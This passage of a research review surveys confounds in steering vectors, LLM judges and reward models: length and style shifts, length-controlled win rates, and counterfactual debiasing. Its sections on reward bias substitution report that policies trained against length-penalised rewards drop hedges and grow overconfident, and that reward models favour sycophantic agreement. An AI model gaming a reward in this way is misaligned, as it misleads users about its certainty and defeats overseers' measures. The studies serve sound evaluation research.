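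Steering caused a significant shift in 424 of 495 tests (86%), one for each combination of three models, 11 datasets and 15 dimensions. Steered texts were more ambiguous in 94% of the tests, more contradictory in 91% and more metaphorical in 76%, although all three features were uncommon. Other shifts varied. Formality fell in 46% of the tests and rose in 30%, and reasoning depth rose in Qwen but fell in Llama and Gemma. Perplexity, a common check for damage from steering, correlated at most 0.38 with any dimension, so it would miss most of these changes.

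These results show that steering disturbs style, but they are weaker evidence that the vectors contain style. Each test pools the texts from positive and negative strengths. If a vector had a formality component, adding the vector would make the text more formal and subtracting it would make the text less formal, so the two effects would largely cancel. A shift that survives the pooling, such as the rise in ambiguity, more likely comes from pushing the activations out of their normal range. One can separate the two effects by measuring the style shift at +α and at −α:

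part that reverses with the vector = (shift at +α − shift at −α) / 2

general disturbance = (shift at +α + shift at −α) / 2

If formality rises by 0.5 at +α and falls by 0.1 at −α, the part of the change that reverses with the sign is 0.3, and the general disturbance, which is the same in both directions, is 0.2. The reversing part is the better estimate of how much style the vector itself contains.

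Adarsh and colleagues also found that the cosine between the behaviour vectors and the style vectors was close to zero in the middle layers, where they steered. But they averaged the cosine over the style dimensions, so a behaviour vector with a cosine of 0.5 with formality and −0.5 with evaluative language would also average zero.

### Restoring the style with a second vector

Adarsh and colleagues then tried to undo the unwanted changes. For each of six dimensions, they computed a style vector d by subtracting the mean activation of texts that scored 0 from that of texts that scored 2. They used unsteered texts for every dimension except repetition, which was too rare in them. While steering with the behaviour vector v, they also added or subtracted d:

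h ← h + αv ± k|α|d

The correction grows with the steering strength α, and k sets its relative size. They tested three variants.

| Variant | How it applies the style vector |
|---|---|
| Same layer | Adds d at the layer where v acts |
| Separate layer | Adds d at the layer where it changes its own dimension most |
| Right-angle part | Adds, at the same layer as v, only the part of d at right angles to v |

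All three leave v unchanged, so any style in v is still there, and the second vector only offsets its effect on the text.

The researchers applied the correction to 11,833 texts in which steering had moved a dimension from one end of the scale to the other. The score returned to its unsteered value in 78.1% of them. The rate was 93% for evaluative language, 83% for formality and 48% for repetition. Removing reasoning that steering had added worked in 96% of cases, but restoring lost reasoning worked in 63%. The three variants performed about equally well.

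In 92.8% of the successful cases, the model still gave a higher probability to the same answer option as under steering alone. The main exception was adding formality in Qwen, where the figure was 61.0%. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that the correction both restored the style and kept the behaviour in about 72% of cases. Behaviour was measured only by which of two options the model gave a higher probability, so this doesn't show whether the written answers still expressed the behaviour.

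The 78% is probably higher than a single correction would achieve. For each text, the researchers tried increasing values of k until one worked. They then reported the best of the three variants for each combination of model, dimension and direction of change. If a useless correction had a 10% chance of producing the right score on each attempt, eight independent attempts would succeed at least once in 57% of cases (1 − 0.9⁸). Extreme scores also tend to move back toward the middle when the judge scores a new text. Repeating the procedure with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the success comes from retrying.

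Adarsh and colleagues list further limits. Someone using the method wouldn't know in advance which texts need correcting, the researchers corrected only one dimension at a time, and too strong a correction can damage the text. Of the 484 successful corrections they read, 74% had no defects and 16% were repetitive. The scores also correlate with word count, at up to about 0.6, so a judge that sees "reasoning depth" return may partly be responding to a longer answer.

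Even so, the method could be a useful test of a trait direction. If steering raises a sycophancy score, and the score stays up after a second vector restores the original length and tone, style is less likely to explain the rise.

### An honesty vector that shortened answers

In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) steered a small chat model, Gemma-2-2b-it, toward honesty so that an LLM judge could compare each original answer with a more honest version. They optimized each steering vector on a single example to make an honest answer more likely after a prompt that invites a dishonest one.

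For sycophancy, the model commented on 300 poems. One prompt asked for an objective answer, and the other said the user really liked the poem. Steering reduced the average length from 593 to 350 characters with the objective prompt, and from 679 to 385 with the other. The researchers note that both sets of answers shrank by similar amounts, so length shouldn't help a judge tell them apart. But a test of the vector itself would compare steered with unsteered answers, which differ in length by about 40%.

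The vector also carried over some wording from its single training answer, because training on one example can't separate that example's honesty from its phrasing. The answer contained the phrase "poem uses", which appeared 51 times without steering and 259 times with it after the flattering prompt.

A second vector, for manipulative advice, gives better evidence that steering affected more than length. Average length changed little, from 947 to 950 characters after neutral prompts and from 915 to 976 after prompts that invited manipulation. In the nine categories that the researchers kept after validation, human annotators still rated the unsteered manipulative answer as more manipulative than the steered one in 89% of cases. But after prompts that invited manipulation, the phrases "I'm an AI" and "I am an AI" appeared 105 times with steering and never without it. Eshuijs and colleagues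 acknowledge that the vector may partly capture hedging and disclaimers. A disclaimer can be part of being honest, for example when the model would otherwise imply medical expertise.

### Common output styles steer best

Style components may matter more than their share of a vector suggests, because some styles are very easy to steer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used the persona vector recipe to build vectors for 36 writing preferences. Six were among the ten most effective in both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capital letters for emphasis. The vectors for rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the ten least effective in both models.

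Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the vectors work best for traits that follow common output styles of language models and affect the whole text. Capital letters aren't a very common output style, though, and a judge may find them easier to recognize than conditional expressions. The 36 preferences also don't include honesty or sycophancy. Still, if a trait vector contains a little formality or list structure, that style may show up in the text at steering strengths too low to change the trait.

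Many vectors that worked on the short questions used to build them had much weaker effects on summaries and emails. Vectors for headers and second-person narration transferred poorly, while the one for tweet style worked better on the new task. So a steering result from short questions may not hold for other kinds of writing.

### Why different directions can steer alike

Successful steering doesn't single out one direction even when the judge is perfect. Venkatesh and Kurapath, whose difference-of-means and principal-component vectors had similar effects despite pointing in different directions, also give a proof. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's logits (the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities) is approximately

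change in logits ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If some vector u has no effect on the logits, so that Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of u works as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

A component of a direction that has no effect on steering can still change the score when the direction is used to read a trait. Suppose an activation has three entries and the rest of the model ignores the third, perhaps because it only records the prompt's layout. Then the directions v = (1, 0, 0) and w = (1, 0, 5) steer identically. Suppose also that one text has the activation (1, 0, 0), which has the trait, and another has (0, 0, 1), which has only the layout.

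| Direction | Score of text with the trait | Score of text with the layout |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 0 |
| w | 0.20 | 0.98 |

A researcher who validated w by steering would find that it works, then use it to monitor conversations and mostly measure layout.

The proof is narrower than this example. It shows only that two different vectors can steer alike for a given J, and only if some directions have no effect under that J. But J changes with the prompt, so two vectors steer alike on every prompt only if their difference has no effect under any J. In a real model, every direction may have at least a slight effect.

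Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore also tested the idea on five traits in two models. They added random vectors of length 1, at right angles to v, and compared the steered texts with those from v alone. The average difference in trait scores over ten random vectors was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. With 50 random vectors, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of v. If v also has length 1, the combined vector has a cosine of 0.71 with v, so the direction changes substantially. If v has length 10, the cosine is 0.995, and similar results are expected because the direction barely changes.

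Random vectors are also a poor model of a style confound, since the results for bullet points and formal tone show that some style directions change the text a great deal. Measuring the style of the steered text can reveal a confound of this kind. A style component that the later layers don't use won't change the text, so detecting it requires testing the direction's scores on texts where trait and style vary separately.

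### What the judge rewards

A judge can also mistake a purely stylistic change for a change in the trait. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had human annotators and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites similar evidence that LLM judges often prefer a pleasing style to factual substance.

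*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) shows in unusual detail how a judge scores sycophancy. The audit covers 8,830 responses by eight versions of Google's Gemini to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. The prompts fall into seven categories, including demands for praise, claims of authority and requests for help with unethical acts. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was one of the eight versions and scored each response from 1 to 5.

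In a sample of 1,200 responses, the correlation between length and judged sycophancy was +0.18. It was +0.55 for prompts in which the user claimed authority, and −0.16 for prompts that demanded praise, where the most sycophantic answers tended to be short and effusive. Keough suggests that the positive correlations may arise because judges reward length, or because longer answers contain more flattery, since praise adds words.

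Keough argues that a judge biased only by length would produce a positive correlation in every category. One category has a negative correlation, so length can't be the only influence on the scores. The judge could still be biased in that category, however. If short answers there are much more sycophantic, a judge that scores longer answers higher would weaken the negative correlation without reversing it.

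The judge also often treated polite softening as sycophancy when a response declined a request with phrases such as "I respect your perspective, but". Almost 19% of all responses scored 3 or more for sycophancy even though the judge had classified them as refusing or challenging the user. A vector that added polite phrases to refusals could therefore raise the sycophancy score without making the model comply more often.

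The graded scores are also less reliable than the judge's yes-or-no verdicts. On 73 responses, the judge's verdicts agreed well with the human consensus (kappa 0.78), but its sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.23 with the average human rating. The human panel is a weak standard, because it consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person, and they agreed poorly with one another on the 1-to-5 scale.

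Three more judges scored the same 1,200 responses. For responses that the original judge rated clean, the highest and lowest judges differed by an average of 0.14 points, but for moderately sycophantic ones they differed by 1.66. A steering vector that works without breaking the text will often move responses into this middle range, where the result depends most on the choice of judge. About half of the noise in the scores came from differences between judges, which three votes by the same judge can't average out.

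### Adjusting a comparison for length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test that ranks chat models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. The judge showed the same bias towards longer answers, so a model could raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) corrected for this with a regression, and its method can also be used to compare steered with unsteered text.

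Let p be the chance that the judge prefers the steered text. A logistic regression works with the logit of p, which is log(p / (1 − p)). This turns a probability into a number that can take any value, with 0 for an even chance. The model is

logit(p) = θ + γ tanh(g)

Here g is the length of the steered text minus that of the unsteered text, divided by the standard deviation of this difference. The value of tanh(g) stays between −1 and 1, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The coefficient γ is the effect of length, and θ is the preference that remains when the texts are equally long. AlpacaEval's regression also accounts for the instruction, since models do better on some instructions than on others.

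To see how the regression separates θ from γ, take two groups of comparisons with length gaps g₁ and g₂ and subtract one equation from the other:

logit(p₁) − logit(p₂) = γ (tanh(g₁) − tanh(g₂))

θ cancels, because the same two systems wrote the texts in both groups. The remaining equation gives γ, and putting γ back into either original equation gives θ. The regression does this with all the comparisons at once. To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets g to zero, converts each predicted logit back into a probability and averages over the instructions.

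In an invented case, the judge prefers the steered text 64% of the time when the length gap is 1, and 55% of the time when the texts are equally long. The logits are 0.58 and 0.20, which differ by 0.38. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, γ is 0.38 / 0.76 = 0.5, and the full equation is

logit(p) = 0.2 + 0.5 tanh(g)

| Length gap | Logit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.18 | 45% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 64% |
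| 3 | 0.70 | 67% |

If the steered texts were always one standard deviation longer, the raw win rate would be 64%, 14 points above an even split. Adjusting for length would remove 9 of those points and leave 5. If the steered texts were always one standard deviation shorter, the raw win rate would be 45%, and the vector would seem to reduce a trait that it slightly increases.

The regression can separate θ from γ only if the length gaps vary. If every gap were 1, the data would show only that θ + 0.76γ = 0.58, and many combinations of θ and γ would fit. Strong steering can nearly cause this problem. In the poem experiment with the objective prompt, unsteered answers averaged 593 characters with a standard deviation of 144, and steered answers averaged 350 with a standard deviation of 78. Few steered answers would be as long as the unsteered answer to the same question, so the win rate at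 equal length would mostly be an extrapolation.

According to *RainbowPO* (2024), length control raised the rank correlation between the AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena leaderboards from 0.93 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena ranks models by human users' votes, so the adjusted results are closer to human preferences. But those users also favour longer answers, so the higher correlation doesn't show that length control removed the whole effect of length.

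### Style control on leaderboards

On Chatbot Arena, a user sees two answers from unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference in strengths. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers:

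logit(chance that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is relative to the total:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of only 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20.

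Length had a far larger effect than the three formatting features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

The platform, now called Arena, has since extended the method. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds each answer's emoji count and its sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform began using votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. The regression now has a term for each bias.

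Researchers can add these controls to a steering study fairly easily. They can randomize which text comes first, count words, lists and hedges in both texts, and include the differences in the regression. Reporting the raw result alongside the adjusted one also helps, because the adjustment can remove too much.

### When length carries content

The regression attributes to length everything that varies with length. Suppose the judge in the invented case ignores length but rewards each false claim that an answer corrects, and longer answers correct more claims. Let c be the number of extra corrections in the steered text, with

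logit(p) = 0.2 + 0.8c

c = 0.625 tanh(g)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.2 + 0.5 tanh(g), the same equation as before. The judge's verdicts would be identical, but here the 64% is a fair result, and lowering it to 55% discards a real improvement. If half of the length effect were bias and half were content, the fair figure would be about 60%. The comparisons alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

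Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation in a reasoning problem, which could make an answer both longer and better. The limitations listed for Arena's *sentiment control* include the same difficulty, since positive wording may go along with better answers.

Controlling the length directly helps somewhat. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two models give concise, default and detailed answers to the same 406 clinical cases. An automatic grader checked each answer against criteria written by physicians. Scores, which have a maximum of 1, rose on average by 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. They then used this slope to adjust the scores of all ten models in their study for length. The ranking didn't change with real laboratory reports but changed slightly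 on simpler cases, where one model fell from second place when its score dropped from 0.453 to 0.407.

Because the same model answers the same cases at different lengths, differences between models can't explain the slope. But asking for more detail changes the content as well as the length, and an answer that covers more of the physicians' criteria may deserve its higher score. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis, a check on whether the conclusions depend on length.

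Researchers running a steering study could estimate how much the trait score rises with length by prompting the unsteered model for short and long answers and scoring them with the same judge. To separate length from content, they could have another model pad the short answers with neutral sentences that add no facts or praise. If padding alone raises the trait score, the judge has a length bias, and the size of the increase is the amount to subtract. If only the naturally longer answers score higher, the extra content is the more likely reason.

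The Gemini audit shows why a single slope for length may not be enough. If its correlations are treated as slopes, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scores 0.18 standard deviations higher across all prompts, but 0.16 lower on prompts that demand praise. Adjusting for length with the overall slope would subtract another 0.18 from the answer to a praise prompt, leaving it 0.34 below average and more than doubling the association that the adjustment was meant to remove. On prompts with a claim of authority, the same adjustment would remove only a third of the association. A study that steers on several kinds of prompt therefore needs to estimate the effect of length separately for each kind.

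## Length and style bias in reward models

An LLM judge that favours long answers distorts a measurement, but a reward model with the same bias also changes the chat model, because post-training maximizes the reward. Years of research on this problem show what can happen when one style is removed from a score.

### How length becomes a stand-in for quality

A reward model, usually itself a language model, learns to compute the reward r from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the one people preferred. Training minimizes

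loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ turns the difference between the two rewards into the predicted chance of that preference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer gains reward relative to the rejected one, whatever feature of the text produces the gain. In the dialogue data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used for testing, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. A reward model that knew only which answer was longer would therefore do best by giving it an extra log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Length is also much easier to detect than helpfulness.

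*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) linked chat models' long answers to a bias toward length in preference data. That bias can be small. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that preferred answers in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Yet training on two such datasets produced answers about twice as long on average.

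*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) explains why an ordinary test can miss a reward model's length bias. If annotators tend to favour longer answers, a reward model that relies on length will also do well on held-out pairs from the same source. It fails during reinforcement learning, when the chat model writes answers unlike those in the data and can raise its reward by adding words.

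### Four ways to train the bias out

| Fix | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | A small model absorbs simple patterns during training, and developers then discard it | Simple patterns are bias |
| Length term | Training attributes part of each preference to the difference in length | The bias is proportional to length |
| Fitted curve | Training makes the reward uncorrelated with a learned function of length | Length carries no information about quality |
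| Counterfactual pairs | Extra training pairs make the answer with the unwanted feature lose | The feature is a flaw |

Shen and colleagues used the two-expert method. They trained a large reward model together with a small one that received noisy input, and combined their outputs to predict each preference. Training then put less pressure on the large model to learn whatever the small one already predicted. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another.

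This method does not restrict the small model to length. In a comparison of model sizes, the version with 7.1 billion parameters predicted preferences with 66.7% accuracy, close to the main model's 67.5%. Length alone would probably not reach that accuracy, so the method may also discard useful information.

Direct preference optimization needs a different fix because it has no separate reward model. It trains the chat model on the pairs directly and treats the following quantity as the reward:

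r = β log(π / π₀)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability from the starting model, and β controls how closely training keeps the two together. Park and colleagues add a length term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

At the start of training, π equals π₀ and both rewards are zero. If α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the bracket equals 1. The formula then gives the preference a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, and the size of the update is proportional to the remaining 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the update is proportional to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

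In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this kept answers much closer to their original length. It raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by close to 20% on the dialogues and 15% on a summarization task, compared with ordinary training that gave the same average length.

Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs. But on answers that the trained models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward, even with the length term, so a check on the training pairs alone would have missed the bias.

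Both the length term and a fixed penalty per token assume that length bias grows linearly. Zhao and colleagues instead fitted a curve, using a small neural network that predicts the reward from length alone. Their method, FiMi-RM, alternates between updating this curve and training the reward model to predict preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the curve's predictions. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A linear penalty with the slope of the steep part would therefore overcorrect for longer answers. If the bias reached 1 point at 100 tokens and stayed there, the penalty would subtract 4 points from a 400-token answer instead of 1.

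The table shows how often the reward models built on Gemma2-9B picked the answer people preferred. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality.

| Method | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
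| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

The methods have similar overall accuracy, but the uncorrected model does slightly worse than chance when people preferred the shorter answer. FiMi-RM nearly closes the gap. It also had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons (two base models, each with two ways of using the reward), beating the next best method by 1.2 to 3.3 points.

Equal accuracy in the two columns may not be the right target, though. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer a detailed answer, in which case a reward uncorrelated with length leaves out part of what they value.

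### Counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues to make 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. They then computed two figures for four reward models and three LLM judges:

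- Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

The models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs and the structured one in 89.5%. Average miscalibration across the five features was 39.4%. Miscalibration for structure was only about 15% in the reward models, because people liked lists too. For jargon and vagueness, it exceeded 50%.

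A reward model can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the sycophantic answer in half the pairs and the model prefers it in the other half, both have a skew of 50% but they never agree. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was near the human figure, but their choices differed from people's in 40.6% of pairs.

Some of these preferences come from the training data. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. But the reward models seem to exaggerate such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

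To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

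Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 points) and jargon (17.1), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Overcorrection is likely with this design because the feature appears only in losing answers, so the model learns to penalize it rather than ignore it. GPT-4o also rewrote only the losing answers, so the model could learn to treat GPT-4o's writing style as a sign of a losing answer. Adding the feature to some of the winning answers would reduce both problems.

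### Reward models that now penalize length

Some newer reward models have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and three from the Skywork series. They gave each model a choice between a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. They then replaced the correct solution with a longer version averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should be right equally often in both cases.

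Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the finished models. They computed the difference between the mean last-token activations for long and short correct solutions at the last layer. They then subtracted each activation's component along the direction of this difference before the model computed the reward. The table gives the percentage of correct choices before and after this edit.

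| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model did better than chance only when the correct solution was also the long one. After the edit, its accuracy was slightly below chance whether the correct solution was long or short. The four newer models did worse by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was long, and the edit reduced this loss to between 3 and 6.4 points. Their developers had curated the training data to avoid a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. However, a language model had rewritten only the long solutions, so part of the loss could come from its style or the errors it introduced.

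The newer models don't penalize length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks the best answer above worse ones, their rewards had rank correlations with length between 0.27 and 0.47. The edit raised these correlations slightly, but in the DeBERTa model, which favored longer answers, it reduced the correlation from 0.611 to 0.067.

Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, and the AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out only an average loss of 5 points or more. Still, the models kept most of their ability to rank answers.

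### Hedges and stated confidence

Reward models also penalize hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and left the wrong one unhedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Removing a hedging direction reduced the drop to less than 2 points in every model.

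The edited models retained some information about uncertainty. They mostly preferred the unhedged answer on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged answer on questions where they didn't. This suggests that an edit can remove a general dislike of hedges but keep the signal for when a hedge is appropriate, which is encouraging for honesty directions. On RewardBench 2, the edit changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain on average than the previously preferred ones (3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40).

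In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label with the highest reward and whether the model was right. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the larger Skywork-Qwen model but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama. Removing only half of each component left the correlation unchanged in Skywork-Llama and raised it from 0.27 to 0.33 in the AllenAI model. The best removal strength therefore depends on the model, and finding it requires questions with known answers.

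### Sycophancy and model style

The same edit worked poorly for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models gave the highest reward to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement with the user often lowered this rate, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correct suggestion on questions they would otherwise get wrong. On the MMLU questions, the AllenAI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics questions, it accepted more wrong suggestions than before.

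Buchan found the same loss of correct agreement in a chat model, also using a direction for agreement in general. A direction that contrasts false with true agreement might do better, but Fein and colleagues' linear classifier separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77. They read only the last layer of reward models, and the distinction may exist earlier in the network, since Vennemeyer and colleagues got above 0.97 in the later middle layers of chat models.

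They also found that rewards depend on which model an answer sounds like. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable 4,800 answers were under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. Averaged over the ten language models, the absolute correlations were only about 0.1. But all five reward models gave higher rewards to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This model's typical answers may be better, but they may also resemble the preferred answers in the reward models' training data.

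Fein and colleagues conclude that a simple linear edit can't remove this preference for model styles, but their evidence is weaker here than for sycophancy. A linear classifier distinguished styles with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered this to 0.53 to 0.62, close to the result for hedging. Measuring the rewards after such an edit would test the conclusion better.

### When a length penalty makes a model overconfident

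In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested what happens to other biases when training penalizes length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the Skywork-Llama reward model, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares no penalty with the largest one.

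| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Someone who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success.

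Lamparth and colleagues use the term bias substitution for training that exploits a different bias once the first no longer raises the reward. Hedges use up tokens and reward models already penalize them, so dropping them is an easy way to shorten an answer. But dropping hedges probably doesn't explain all of the growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy. If both were measured on the same questions, the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy. The shorter answers may also have left out reasoning that the model needed.

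### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the swap

Their theoretical argument has four steps:

1. A reward model relies on several features, such as length and confidence, that tend to occur together.
2. A fix estimates the effect of one feature on a fixed set of answers and subtracts it. On those answers, the fix works by construction.
3. Training then moves the chat model toward whatever the edited reward favours, so its new answers differ from the fixed set.
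4. Which answers it can move toward depends on the starting model, and the fixed set contains no information about that.

In the invented example below, the reward is quality plus confidence plus length, and the fix removes length from the reward. Each starting model can write two answers, and training makes it choose the one with the higher reward.

| Starting model | Answer | Quality | Confidence | Length | Reward before | Reward after |
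|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Padded | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A | Concise | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | Careful | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| B | Bold | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Model A switches from the padded answer to the concise one, and quality rises from 2 to 3. Model B switches from the careful answer to the bold one, and quality falls from 3 to 2, even though the reward model, the fix and any fixed test set are the same. In model B, the length bias had been hiding the effect of the confidence bias.

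Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the possible outcomes by what happens to the trained model's answers:

| | Other biases don't change | Other biases change |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality doesn't change | No effect | Substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. Measuring quality and the other biases on answers the model writes after training is enough to distinguish these four outcomes. The guarantee covers only measured biases, so an unmeasured one could still grow.

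The survey in the same paper covers 30 published fixes. For five of them, quality fell in some setting, and for two of those five the drop appeared in new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. The papers on another 12 report that quality rose in the trained or selected answers, but not whether other biases changed. The papers on the remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of such answers. The evidence therefore can't rule out a swap for any of the 30 fixes, though that doesn't mean a swap took place.

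One of the new tests used a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled across all prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But when a reward model picks the best of 64 answers to one prompt, only the correlation within that prompt matters. That correlation became negative in all four newer reward models, and in three of them it was larger in magnitude than before. On mathematics problems, the answers one model selected were correct 3.6 percentage points less often.

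The edit by Fein and colleagues did better in this setting. It reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval, and the edited models' choices beat those of the original models in four of five cases. The exception was the AllenAI model, where the edited version's choices won only 46.2% of the time. The average accuracy of the selected mathematics answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues computed new length directions instead of reusing the ones from mathematics problems. This fits the finding of Merzouk and colleagues that length probes often don't work on a different dataset.

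### What carries over to trait directions

Fein and colleagues compute their edit from a difference of means, the same method used for most trait directions, so it is good evidence that such a direction can capture much of a model's response to length or hedging. The size of the effect may be different in chat models, because a reward model is trained to give a finished answer a single score, whereas researchers usually take trait directions from the middle layers of a chat model.

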